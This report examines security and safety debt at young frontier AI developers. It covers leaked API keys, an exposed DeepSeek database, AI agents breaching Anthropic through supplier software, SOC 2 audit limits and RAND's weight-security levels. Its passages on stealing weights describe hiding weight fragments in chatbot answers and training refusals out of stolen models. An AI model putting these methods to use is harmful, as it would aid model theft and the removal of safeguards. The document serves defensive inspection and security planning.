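# Security and safety debt in new frontier AI developers

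## What security and safety debt means, and which developers are new

Security debt is the security weaknesses that a company knows about or could find but leaves unrepaired while it grows. Safety debt is the testing, staffing, procedures and documentation that a company has postponed, though they are meant to keep its AI model from causing harm. Both terms extend "technical debt", an older software engineering term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. They matter in AI because several companies have gone from founding to training highly capable models within a year or so, which leaves little time to build a security department. A regulator, board member, investor or large customer dealing with such a company has to judge how much security and safety work it has put off.

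Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. Training produces a set of files containing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights take an enormous amount of computing power to produce but can be copied with a disk and a connection, and whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Once these open-weight models are released, there is no longer a risk of the weights being stolen, though the question of what people can do with them remains.

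This report often refers to safety frameworks and model cards. A safety framework sets out how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such commitments were still voluntary. A model card, also called a system card, accompanies the release of a particular model and reports its capabilities, limits and safety tests.

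### The debt comparison and its limits

The comparison to debt goes back to Cunningham (1992), *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on a program for managing short-term investments. A small team had grown the program from a working prototype, rewriting the mature parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. He argued that a little debt speeds development, provided the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite. If the rewrite never happens, every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest, and enough of it can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

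In *Technical Debt*, Fowler (2019) gives an example in which adding a feature to a program with a confusing structure takes six days, when it would take four with a clear structure. The two extra days are the interest. Suppose the confusing structure had saved ten days at the start. After five such features the saving is gone, and each further feature is a net loss. Repair also takes more work over time, because new code comes to depend on the old and any rewrite has to touch all of it.

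Security debt works the same way. A ten-person company might put one administrator password into a script so that everybody can start training runs. Replacing it that week would take an hour. Two years later, four hundred people and a hundred scripts rely on the same password, some former employees still know it, and nobody can change it without stopping work. The company may have taken on this debt knowingly. *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain Based Systems* (2019) separates intentional from unintentional security debt, and says intentional debt can be tolerable if the risk is marginal and somebody keeps it under control. Debt that stays invisible can build up into a significant risk, so the definition above includes "knowable" weaknesses, those that a competent check would have found.

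Industry statistics use a narrower definition. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) counts only known flaws that have stayed open for more than a year, and by that measure 82% of organisations carry security debt, up from 74% the year before. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. Even if the true share is considerably lower, an inspector can learn almost nothing about whether a developer is behind its peers from the mere fact that it has security debt. The one-year rule also works badly for new companies, because a firm founded ten months ago has no security debt by that definition, however careless it has been.

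A start-up takes on safety debt if, for example, it releases its first model without testing whether it gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen, because the test would need outside biologists and an extra month. Thousands of customers then build products on the model. If the company later runs the test and finds that the model does give such help, withdrawing it will break those products. The next model may have the same fault because it is trained partly on the first one's answers.

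Safety debt and security debt overlap. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, a review of 60 studies, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) associate safety with accidental failures and security with deliberate attacks, but note that a security breach can cause unsafe behaviour and that weak safety mechanisms can give attackers a way in. Postponed testing came up in 17 of the 60 studies and missing documentation in 15. These counts reflect what researchers choose to write about, so they don't measure how often companies fall short.

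A loan is an imperfect model for this kind of debt because attackers don't follow a repayment schedule. The interest Cunningham described builds up a few minutes of work at a time, but one break-in can make the whole security debt due overnight, and later repairs can't recover a stolen copy of the weights. It is also possible that no break-in ever happens. A company with shared passwords can go for years without one, so a clean record is weak evidence of good practice.

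Security and safety debt can also harm people other than those who took it on. Slow, tangled code mostly hurts the company that wrote it, but when customers' private conversations leak or a model helps somebody commit a crime, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision to postpone the work. A company that considers only the harm to itself will therefore postpone more than it should. This is probably the best argument for letting outsiders set requirements, and it has no real parallel in ordinary technical debt.

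### Which developers are new

Here, a new entrant is a company that began training models near the frontier in 2023 or later, and an established developer is one that began earlier. Founding dates and the dates of first large models are easy to find, but headcounts are rough and go out of date within months.

Anthropic's headcount is the most reliable because it comes from the company's registration filing for a share listing. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had roughly 4,500 in July 2026, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026). Two counts for Google DeepMind differ by more than a quarter. Woo's *Google DeepMind* (2025) gives 5,600, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives about 4,013 for March 2026. The gap may be partly because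 they draw the boundary between DeepMind and the rest of Google differently. The last figure for Cohere, from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, appears to date from late 2023.

| Developer | Class | Founded | First large model | Latest dated headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | established | 2010 (as DeepMind) | Gopher, 2021 | 5,600 in 2025 (Woo); about 4,013 in March 2026 (Revelio Labs) |
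| OpenAI | established | 2015 | GPT-3, 2020 | about 4,500 in July 2026 (Palazzolo) |
| Anthropic | established | 2021 | 52-billion-parameter research model, 2021 | about 5,300 in September 2026 (EconoTimes) |
| Meta | established | 2004 | OPT-175B, 2022 | – |
| Cohere | established | 2019 | first commercial language models, 2021 | 275, about late 2023 (Pasricha) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | established | 2019 | GLM-130B, 2022 | – |
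| Mistral | new | 2023 | Mistral 7B, 2023 | – |
| xAI | new | 2023 | Grok-1, 2023 | – |
| DeepSeek | new | 2023 | DeepSeek LLM, 2023 | – |
| Moonshot | new | 2023 | first Kimi model, 2023 | – |
| Safe Superintelligence | new | 2024 | none by the end of 2025 | – |
| Reflection AI | new | 2024 | none by the end of 2025 | – |
| Thinking Machines | new | 2025 | none by the end of 2025 | – |

The founding year listed for Meta is the social network's, which makes Meta's AI work look older than it is. Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines count as new entrants because their founders set them up to train frontier models, whether or not they had released one. A company that has not released a model can still hold valuable weights, but outsiders have no model card to read. The blanks in the headcount column make it harder to compare companies from outside, but an investor or regulator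 can ask for the number.

Established developers can also be unsettled. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis was leaving his post as its chief executive by August 2026, when Nolan (2026) reported on the laboratory's troubles in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

### Young, fast-growing or small

The complaint that new AI companies neglect security and safety conflates three hypotheses: that young firms lag, that fast-growing firms lag, and that small firms lag. Most new entrants are young, and many are also small and growing quickly, so studying them alone can't show whether age, growth or size is responsible. Established developers are more useful for this because they have some of these traits without the others.

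A fast-scaling developer is one of any age whose staff, computing power or users have at least doubled within a year. Anthropic is the clearest case. It trained a large model before 2023, but its staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 twenty-one months later, an average growth factor of about 2.7 a year.

OpenAI passes less clearly. Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025) counted more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, so the 4,500 in July 2026 represent growth of up to 50% in eight months. In March, Tetley (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. That report already put the headcount at about 4,500, so either hiring had stalled by July or one of the counts was out of date. The case is stronger for user growth, at least for one product. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced that weekly users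 of Codex, its programming agent, had more than tripled in the first two months of 2026, to 1.6 million.

Google DeepMind has grown more slowly. Its staff rose from 2,500 to 5,600 over two years, according to Woo's figures, and its 2023 merger with Google Brain may account for part of the increase.

The hypotheses predict different rankings. If youth is the problem, Anthropic and OpenAI should look better than Mistral or xAI. If growth is the problem, they should look worse than Google DeepMind. If small size is the problem, Cohere should look worse than Anthropic despite being two years older, because its last known headcount was about a twentieth of Anthropic's present one. That count is about three years old, but Cohere would have needed to grow nineteenfold since then to match Anthropic. Anyone who compares the companies' grades in a published safety index has to distinguish between these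 explanations. The remedies also differ. Conditions on entry would suit a problem of youth, while a problem of growth calls for new checks whenever a company doubles in size, whatever its age.

### Reasons to expect a lag, and reasons not to

Some protective work takes the same number of people whatever the size of the company. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch for intrusions around the clock takes at least five people working forty hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Five people are a tenth of the staff at a company of fifty, and about one employee in a thousand at Anthropic. The burden is therefore heavier for small firms, but a young company with a great deal of money can avoid it by hiring more people.

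Growth strains controls because every new employee needs accounts, permissions and training, and controls that worked when everybody knew everybody have to work among strangers. At most 940 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September 2026 can have been there at the end of 2024, so over four fifths had joined within twenty-one months. These figures don't prove that Anthropic's controls failed to keep up, but they show how much growth the controls had to handle. Few of the new entrants can have added that many employees.

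Pressure to catch up is the reason most specific to new entrants. A developer that is behind has to show investors and customers a competitive model soon, and rivals move further ahead while it spends time on safety testing. But leading developers feel competitive pressure too. According to the account Tetley relayed, OpenAI's plan to almost double its staff was an attempt to fend off Anthropic and Google.

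There is also a shortage of researchers and engineers with the experience to train frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that even the best-funded companies have struggled to hire and keep them. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, according to figures Fortune published, it was hiring only about two. It is unclear how far this shortage extends to security and safety work. Banks and cloud providers also train security engineers, so a new developer can recruit from outside the field. People who know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities are probably scarcer, which would make safety debt harder to clear than security debt.

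However, a new company has no old systems to maintain. In Veracode's data, about 28% of flaws stay open for more than two years and 10% for more than five, and a company founded in 2025 cannot have neglected anything of its own for that long. This advantage is limited because a start-up that builds its software from the same open-source libraries as everyone else can import old flaws on its first day. Third-party components account for 66% of what Veracode calls critical debt, meaning long-open flaws that are both severe and highly exploitable.

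Renting computing power helps more. A large cloud provider guards the buildings, maintains the hardware and offers encryption and access-control tools that no fifty-person company could build, which removes part of the fixed cost. But the customer still decides who may log in and which storage is open to the internet, and the provider's protections don't help if the customer gets those settings wrong.

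Many founders have also seen the work done elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence was OpenAI's chief scientist, Mira Murati of Thinking Machines was its chief technology officer, and Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Their experience is mostly in research and product development rather than in running a security department. Still, a new company can set up some procedures early. *Thinking Machines Lab's Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains how outside researchers can report a flaw and commits the company to taking no legal action against those who act in good faith. The company pays no rewards for reports, and it directs concerns about model safety to a separate address. Publishing such a policy takes little effort, but it is harder to find out how fast the company fixes the flaws people report.

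The last reason for optimism is that an obscure company may well attract fewer attackers. This lowers the chance of a loss but does not reduce the debt. Obscurity is also temporary, since a successful release can draw attention within days, while hiring a security team takes months.

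## Inspecting basic security: credentials, databases and suppliers

Much security debt comes from passwords saved in code, databases connected to the internet, accounts that nobody closed, and software from other companies. None of this is specific to AI, so a competent security engineer can inspect it without knowing how to train a model. Before signing anything, a customer or investor can start by reading the company's public code and published policies. Inspectors need written consent to probe the company's systems, and may be breaking the law if they do it without that consent.

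### Listing the systems

The inspector should first ask for a list of every internet address, cloud account, code repository, database and supplier the company uses, with a named person responsible for each. The later checks depend on this list, because nobody will check a system the company has forgotten. A company that doubles its staff in a year can easily lose track of systems. For example, a researcher may set up a database for one experiment, then move to another project and leave it running.

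The company's own list will omit whatever the company has forgotten, so the inspector has to build a second one from outside and compare the two. The cloud-security company Wiz built such a list in January 2025 by mapping the public domains of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found about 30 web addresses that anyone could reach, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot's own page, a status page and documentation. A developer passes if it can explain what each address is for and who looks after it, and fails if nobody can account for some of the machines. A few stray machines are normal at any company, so the time it takes to trace them matters more than their number.

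### Searching code history for secrets

A secret is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a system. Programmers often paste one into their code to get something working, then upload the code to GitHub, a website where companies store and share software. Deleting the secret afterwards doesn't help much, because GitHub keeps the commit history, a record of every saved change, and anyone who can read the code can usually read its old versions.

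In November 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* described a search for secrets belonging to the Forbes AI 50, the magazine's list of prominent private AI companies. Ordinary scanners mostly look at a company's current public files. Wiz also searched full commit histories, gists (short pieces of code that people share outside any project) and the logs of automated jobs. It searched forks (copies of a project under another account) too, including deleted ones.

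Wiz then extended the search to the personal repositories of employees and contributors. Companies' public membership lists are incomplete, so it looked for more people among each company's followers, code contributors and accounts with the company's name in their profile. It compared these with accounts on related sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, and confirmed the likely matches. Wiz also looked for types of key that standard scanners often miss, including keys issued by Z.ai (under its old name, Zhipu) and Moonshot. This is a particular problem for new developers because scanners may not yet recognise the format of the keys they issue when they start selling access to their models.

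The search found verified secrets at 65% of the companies. In security research, "verified" normally means that somebody tested the key and it worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* gives the figure as a share of 50 firms, whereas SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* correctly gives it as a share of the firms with a GitHub footprint. Wiz's introduction mentions 50 companies, which makes the mistake easy, but its findings leave out "the few" that had no GitHub presence. The figure also can't be a share of 50, since 32 companies would be 64% and 33 would be 66%. Wiz did not publish the number it scanned. If it left out between one and ten companies, then between 26 and 32 had leaks, which is 52% to 64% of the full list.

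The smallest company with a leak had 14 members on GitHub and no public repositories, so its secret must have been somewhere other than the company's own public code, perhaps in an employee's personal project. Another company, with 28 members and 60 public repositories, had no exposed secrets. Wiz thinks this company probably manages its secrets well and concludes that leaks are preventable. That is plausible, although one company could also have been lucky. The 14-member company is the more useful example for an inspector because it shows that "we don't publish any code" is not an adequate answer.

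At one company that Wiz did not name, a leaked token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, and employees' keys to another service exposed the training data for many private models. A token that allows downloads can be enough to steal a model's weights. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had leaked keys with management rights over its organisation's account. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had left a key in a plain-text configuration file. Both companies fixed the problem promptly.

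Wiz sells security products and so benefits when leaks look common, but the study's more serious limit is that it had no comparison group of older companies. The Forbes list covers only private firms, so Google and Meta are missing, and many companies on it do not train frontier models. In an earlier study, Wiz assumed that any company with a large enough GitHub presence has exposed secrets. The 65% is therefore no evidence that new developers leak more than established ones, but it is good evidence that leaks are widespread among AI companies, which gives an inspector reason to search for them.

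To pass, a developer should automatically scan every repository it owns, including the history, and block new code that contains a secret. It should also have a rule for employees' personal accounts. Wiz recommends that new staff create a separate GitHub account for work that doesn't reveal their employer and protect it with two-factor authentication. The inspector should then run an independent scan. Even one live key is a failure, and the severity depends on what the key opens and how long it keeps working after someone reports it.

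xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did badly on both counts in 2025. A member of its technical staff had published a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site. Some were unreleased versions of xAI's Grok chatbot, and others appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. Within hours of that message, the repository was gone from GitHub. The key let its holder put questions to the models. There was no sign that it exposed user data, and a key of this kind does not normally let anyone copy the weights.

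A second xAI key appeared on GitHub that July. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) traced it to Marko Elez, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and reported that it gave access to more than four dozen models. Elez seems to have acted quickly on an emailed warning. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* reported that the key disappeared from GitHub soon after the email but still worked the next day. Deleting the file doesn't remove copies that other people have already made, so the company has to revoke the key, which makes its systems stop accepting it.

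An inspector can easily test revocation by asking the company to replace a real key during the visit and timing how long it takes. If the engineers can't replace the key without stopping training runs, or don't know which programs use it, the company has the shared-password problem and will have to solve it in a hurry when a key leaks.

### Looking for services open to the internet

The inspector next checks which of the listed addresses respond to anyone on the internet. That is expected of a public website, but a database should almost never do it. If a database has to be reachable from outside, it should require a login and accept connections only from known network addresses.

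Wiz mapped DeepSeek's 30 or so addresses, looked beyond the usual web connections and, within minutes, found a database that anyone could open without signing in. One table held over a million log entries, including users' chat messages in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz had full control over the database, so an intruder could have read, altered or deleted records. Depending on how DeepSeek had configured the software, an intruder might also have been able to take passwords and other files from the server. Wiz did not try this and only listed what was in the database.

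Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long the database was exposed. The log entries began on 6 January 2025, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, after DeepSeek had secured the database. But the exposure could have begun after the first log entry, or before it if DeepSeek had deleted older logs.

Accounts of how fast the company reacted vary, but all describe a quick response. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* puts it at half an hour after Wiz's message. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak said less than an hour in Satter's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, and CyberScoop wrote "within hours". Wiz thought others had probably found the database first, in which case even a fast repair came too late.

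This failure fits the idea of security debt well. DeepSeek was less than two years old and had just become famous for its R1 model, which was why Wiz looked at it. The weakness had probably done the company no harm while few people were interested. Closing it took under an hour, so little work had been left undone, but DeepSeek evidently had nobody whose job was to look for such weaknesses. A developer passes this step if it scans its own addresses from outside at least daily and can produce the results, along with the dates when it closed any weaknesses the scans found. A clean scan on the day of the inspection is weaker evidence, because the company knew the inspector was coming.

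### Checking sign-in and access rights

A leaked credential does more damage when it opens many systems. Each of the two xAI keys opened dozens of models, while a key that opens one model for one week would do little damage. The inspector therefore needs to find out who can sign in, how they prove their identity, and how much they can then reach.

The simplest method is to compare the list of active accounts with the payroll. Every account should belong to a current employee, a named contractor or a program that somebody is responsible for. The inspector then picks ten people who left recently and checks that each one's access ended on their last day. Accounts that stay open for weeks after someone leaves, or that several people share, count as failures. So do important systems that accept a password without a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key.

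It is harder to judge whether people have more access than they need. A reasonable start is to ask how many employees can change the production systems, then ask a few of them when they last did so. Many won't have done so for months. Companies tend to grant broad permissions early, when ten people do every job, and taking them back later causes arguments. At a developer growing as fast as Anthropic, an access review from the previous year doesn't cover most of the current accounts.

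The list should also include people outside the company. Elez worked for the US government, and an inspector at xAI would want to know why he had a key to so many of the company's models, who approved it and when it was due to expire.

### Checking suppliers

Even if a developer protects its own software well, attackers can still get in through a supplier's. Like other businesses, AI companies buy programs for payroll, sales, recruitment and messaging, and connect them so they can share data. An attacker could exploit any of these connections, and the developer has only limited control over the suppliers' code.

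In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours through business software from outside suppliers. Four former DOGE staff had founded Cathedral months earlier. According to its draft report, the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, noted that Cathedral had worked under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, and that neither company had named the suppliers.

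Anthropic confirmed the entry but said it was limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language article that gives the fullest summary of the Washington Post's original reporting, states that the researchers reached business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic says that they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. It switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed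 a fix.

The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both have a stake in how the episode looks. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and government agencies, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to its suppliers' software. Cathedral's figure of twelve hours could still be right if it counted only the time spent on the suppliers' software.

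Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem, and that Anthropic could have done better even though connections to outside applications are hard for every company to manage. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, had also criticised the company's reliance on ordinary commercial software.

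If Anthropic's account of the failed first attempt is right, its own software held up for days but its supplier connections did not, so an inspector should grade the two separately. Anthropic is an established developer with thousands of employees, so neither youth nor small size can explain the weakness in its supplier connections. Its rapid growth might, but neither side has released enough information to tell.

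A developer passes this step if it can show, for every supplier, which data the supplier's software can access, who approved the connection, and how to cut it off. Anthropic did well on cutting off access. The most common failure is probably software with more access than it needs, such as an interview-scheduling tool that can also read the whole company's messages. Another warning sign is a supplier that appears in payment records but not on the security team's list.

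### What a SOC 2 report certifies

Suppliers, including new AI developers, usually send a SOC 2 report when a customer asks about security. For this report, an independent accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and gives its opinion. The criteria cover security, which is compulsory, and availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, which are optional. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. There is no SOC 2 certificate, although companies often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

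The auditor's opinion covers only the system that the company describes, and the company decides where that system ends. A developer could get a clean report on its chatbot service while leaving out the research computers that hold its unreleased weights. It can also leave out the controls that its suppliers operate. The company also chooses its own controls, provided they meet the criteria, and the auditor tests them on samples. If the control is a quarterly review of access rights, the auditor will check that the reviews took place but may not notice that the reviewers approved far too much access. An employee's personal GitHub account would often fall outside the audit, so the 14-member company in Wiz's study could in principle have had a clean report. A SOC 2 auditor does not test whether a model is dangerous, so the report gives a customer no information about that kind of safety debt.

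All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 *Delve*, by the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), accused the start-up of the same name of faking audit work. Delve sold software that used AI agents to gather evidence for SOC 2 and similar audits, and promised to finish in days what usually takes weeks or months. In January it told *Inc.* that it had over 1,000 customers in more than 50 countries. DeepDelver alleged that Delve invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and sent customers to firms that signed whatever they received.

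The fraud allegations against Delve are unproven but specific enough to take seriously. They draw on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports, and Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* puts the number of SOC 2 reports examined at 494. The claims listed in Shnider's *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* (2026) include notes of board meetings that never happened and risk assessments copied word for word across nearly 500 clients. But much of the later commentary repeats the same anonymous document. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* says he has not verified it, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the claims as accusations throughout. Shnider works for an assessment firm and Captain Compliance sells compliance services, so both gain if customers lose faith in a cheap rival.

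An inspector can act on the allegations against Delve without knowing whether they are true. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) points to the gap between what is written in a report and what happens inside the supplier's systems, and that gap exists even when auditors are honest. IANS adds that if a certification turns out to be worthless, the companies that relied on it may be legally exposed.

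The inspector should confirm that the firm that signed the report holds a licence, then read the description of the system, the dates covered and the list of exceptions, where the auditor records controls that failed. It is also worth repeating the auditor's tests of two or three controls on fresh examples. If the report mentions a board meeting about security, somebody who attended should be able to say what the board discussed. A new developer may have only a Type I report, or none, without being careless, because a Type II report requires months of operation to examine. The inspector then has to rely more on direct checks.

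### Checking that outsiders can report flaws

Outsiders found the DeepSeek database and both xAI keys. Such discoveries help a company only if the finder can reach someone able to act. In Wiz's study of the Forbes AI 50, almost half of the warnings it sent either never reached the company or got no reply. Wiz counted warnings and did not publish how many companies answered, so this does not show that half of the companies ignored it. Wiz also found that many of the companies had no official channel for reports.

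DeepSeek had no obvious channel for reporting security flaws in January 2025. According to Silicon UK, Wiz sent its warning about the open database to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Someone evidently read it, since the database was closed soon afterwards, but Wiz never got an answer. xAI did have a channel, a HackerOne programme that pays for reports, and its security team told GitGuardian to use it. But GitGuardian had sent its first alert to the employee who leaked the key. A good channel would not have helped there unless staff also knew they had to pass such warnings on.

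The standard remedy is a vulnerability disclosure policy like the one at Thinking Machines Lab. The company promises not to sue researchers and, if a third party sues them, to take reasonable steps to make it known that the research was authorised. In return, researchers must take no more data than they need to prove the flaw, stop as soon as they come across personal data or passwords, and keep their findings confidential until both sides agree on disclosure.

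The policy excludes services that Thinking Machines doesn't own or control, so an intrusion through software from a supplier like Cathedral would generally fall outside it. It also excludes results from automated scanners unless the researcher demonstrates that an attacker could exploit them. This sensibly guards against floods of worthless reports, but it causes a problem with leaked keys. The most direct way to demonstrate that a key works is to use it, and the policy tells researchers who come across credentials to stop and report them. The company could resolve this by stating that it accepts reports of untested keys.

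An inspector can test a vulnerability reporting channel by sending a harmless report. The company passes if a person replies within a few working days with a name and a reference number, and fails if nobody replies or the reply comes from a sales department. The inspector should also ask for the last ten genuine reports and the date on which the company fixed each one. Larger developers can employ someone to handle reports full time. Anthropic, for example, has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as its head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek.

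Model safety problems need their own reporting channel. Thinking Machines has a separate address for them but excludes them from its disclosure policy, so someone who reports that a model will explain how to make a pathogen does not get the policy's legal protection. There may be good reasons to handle safety and security reports separately, since the engineer who repairs a database is rarely the right person to retrain a model. The inspector should also send a test message to the safety address and find out who reads it and whether that person can delay a release.

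## Judging how well model weights are protected

Weights need a separate inspection because they hold most of what a developer has paid for and are easy to carry away. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At the prices of the time, running such a model cost less than half a US cent for about 750 words. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to work that out from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that for many providers the trained model is the entire product. A competitor with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training.

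RAND put the storage needed for frontier weights in the terabytes, so a few ordinary drives can hold them. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two and a quarter hours. If the hardware limits outbound traffic to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes 93 days, which gives a security team much longer to notice.

Once someone steals a copy of a model's weights, nobody can recall it, and most of the safeguards stop working. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate filters that block dangerous answers. The filters stay on the developer's servers, so a thief can run the model without them. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The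 developer could not ban the people using it or send them a corrected version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) adds that thieves do not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

How well a company needs to protect its model's weights depends on what the model can do. The theft of a mediocre chatbot hurts mainly its owner, so a regulator has little reason to care. If a stolen model can help somebody make a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

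### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting old software flaws to bribing staff. RAND interviewed 32 experts, about half of whom work or have worked at AI companies, and used their views to estimate which attackers could carry out each method. From these estimates, it developed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop.

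| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random | Sign-in with a second proof of identity; access logs; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; physical security keys for sensitive access; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive access; a programme to detect insider threats |
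| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of weights during use; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one route. A company whose data centre hardware meets SL4 could still have its weights stolen from a forgotten copy on a test server.

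The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a new developer. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An outsider who takes over an employee's laptop can do much of what the employee can, so a company without protection against insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2, but differed over details at SL3. They disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some said the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

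Limits on the rate of output also divided them. A popular chatbot sends out a lot of text, so its limit has to be high, and an intruder on the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced those answers. The check is meant to slow covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years, as a step from SL3 towards SL4.

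RAND describes its lists of controls as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It therefore issues no certificate for SL3, and a developer that claims to meet that level is relying on its own assessment.

### Additions to the scale since 2024

RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgements, correct the formatting and extend an appendix on attack methods. Two documents from 2026 build on the scale without changing its five levels.

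Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote the first, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies. It is a preliminary draft that focuses on work companies must begin years ahead, such as building secure facilities and influencing chip design. The standard is meant to stop an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and physical limits on bandwidth would slow any copying even if every other defence failed. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

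The other addition, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to the techniques and design know-how that make models better. A spy can pick up some of these from a few lines of code or a brief conversation, so limits on large file transfers don't protect them. The paper therefore proposes a separate scale, ISL1 to ISL5, which relies mainly on dividing up knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. A developer that quotes a security level should say which scale it means.

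### Known leaks and insider cases

RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, whose weights had permanently leaked, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These findings are consistent because the developers of LLaMA and the Mistral model had given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break in.

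Meta shared complete copies of LLaMA's weights with researchers, and in March 2023 somebody posted them online. Meta's own security could not protect those copies. Meta relied on every recipient to keep a promise not to share them, so a single breach could make the weights public. Meta could have let researchers query a model on its own servers instead, although some research requires direct access to the weights.

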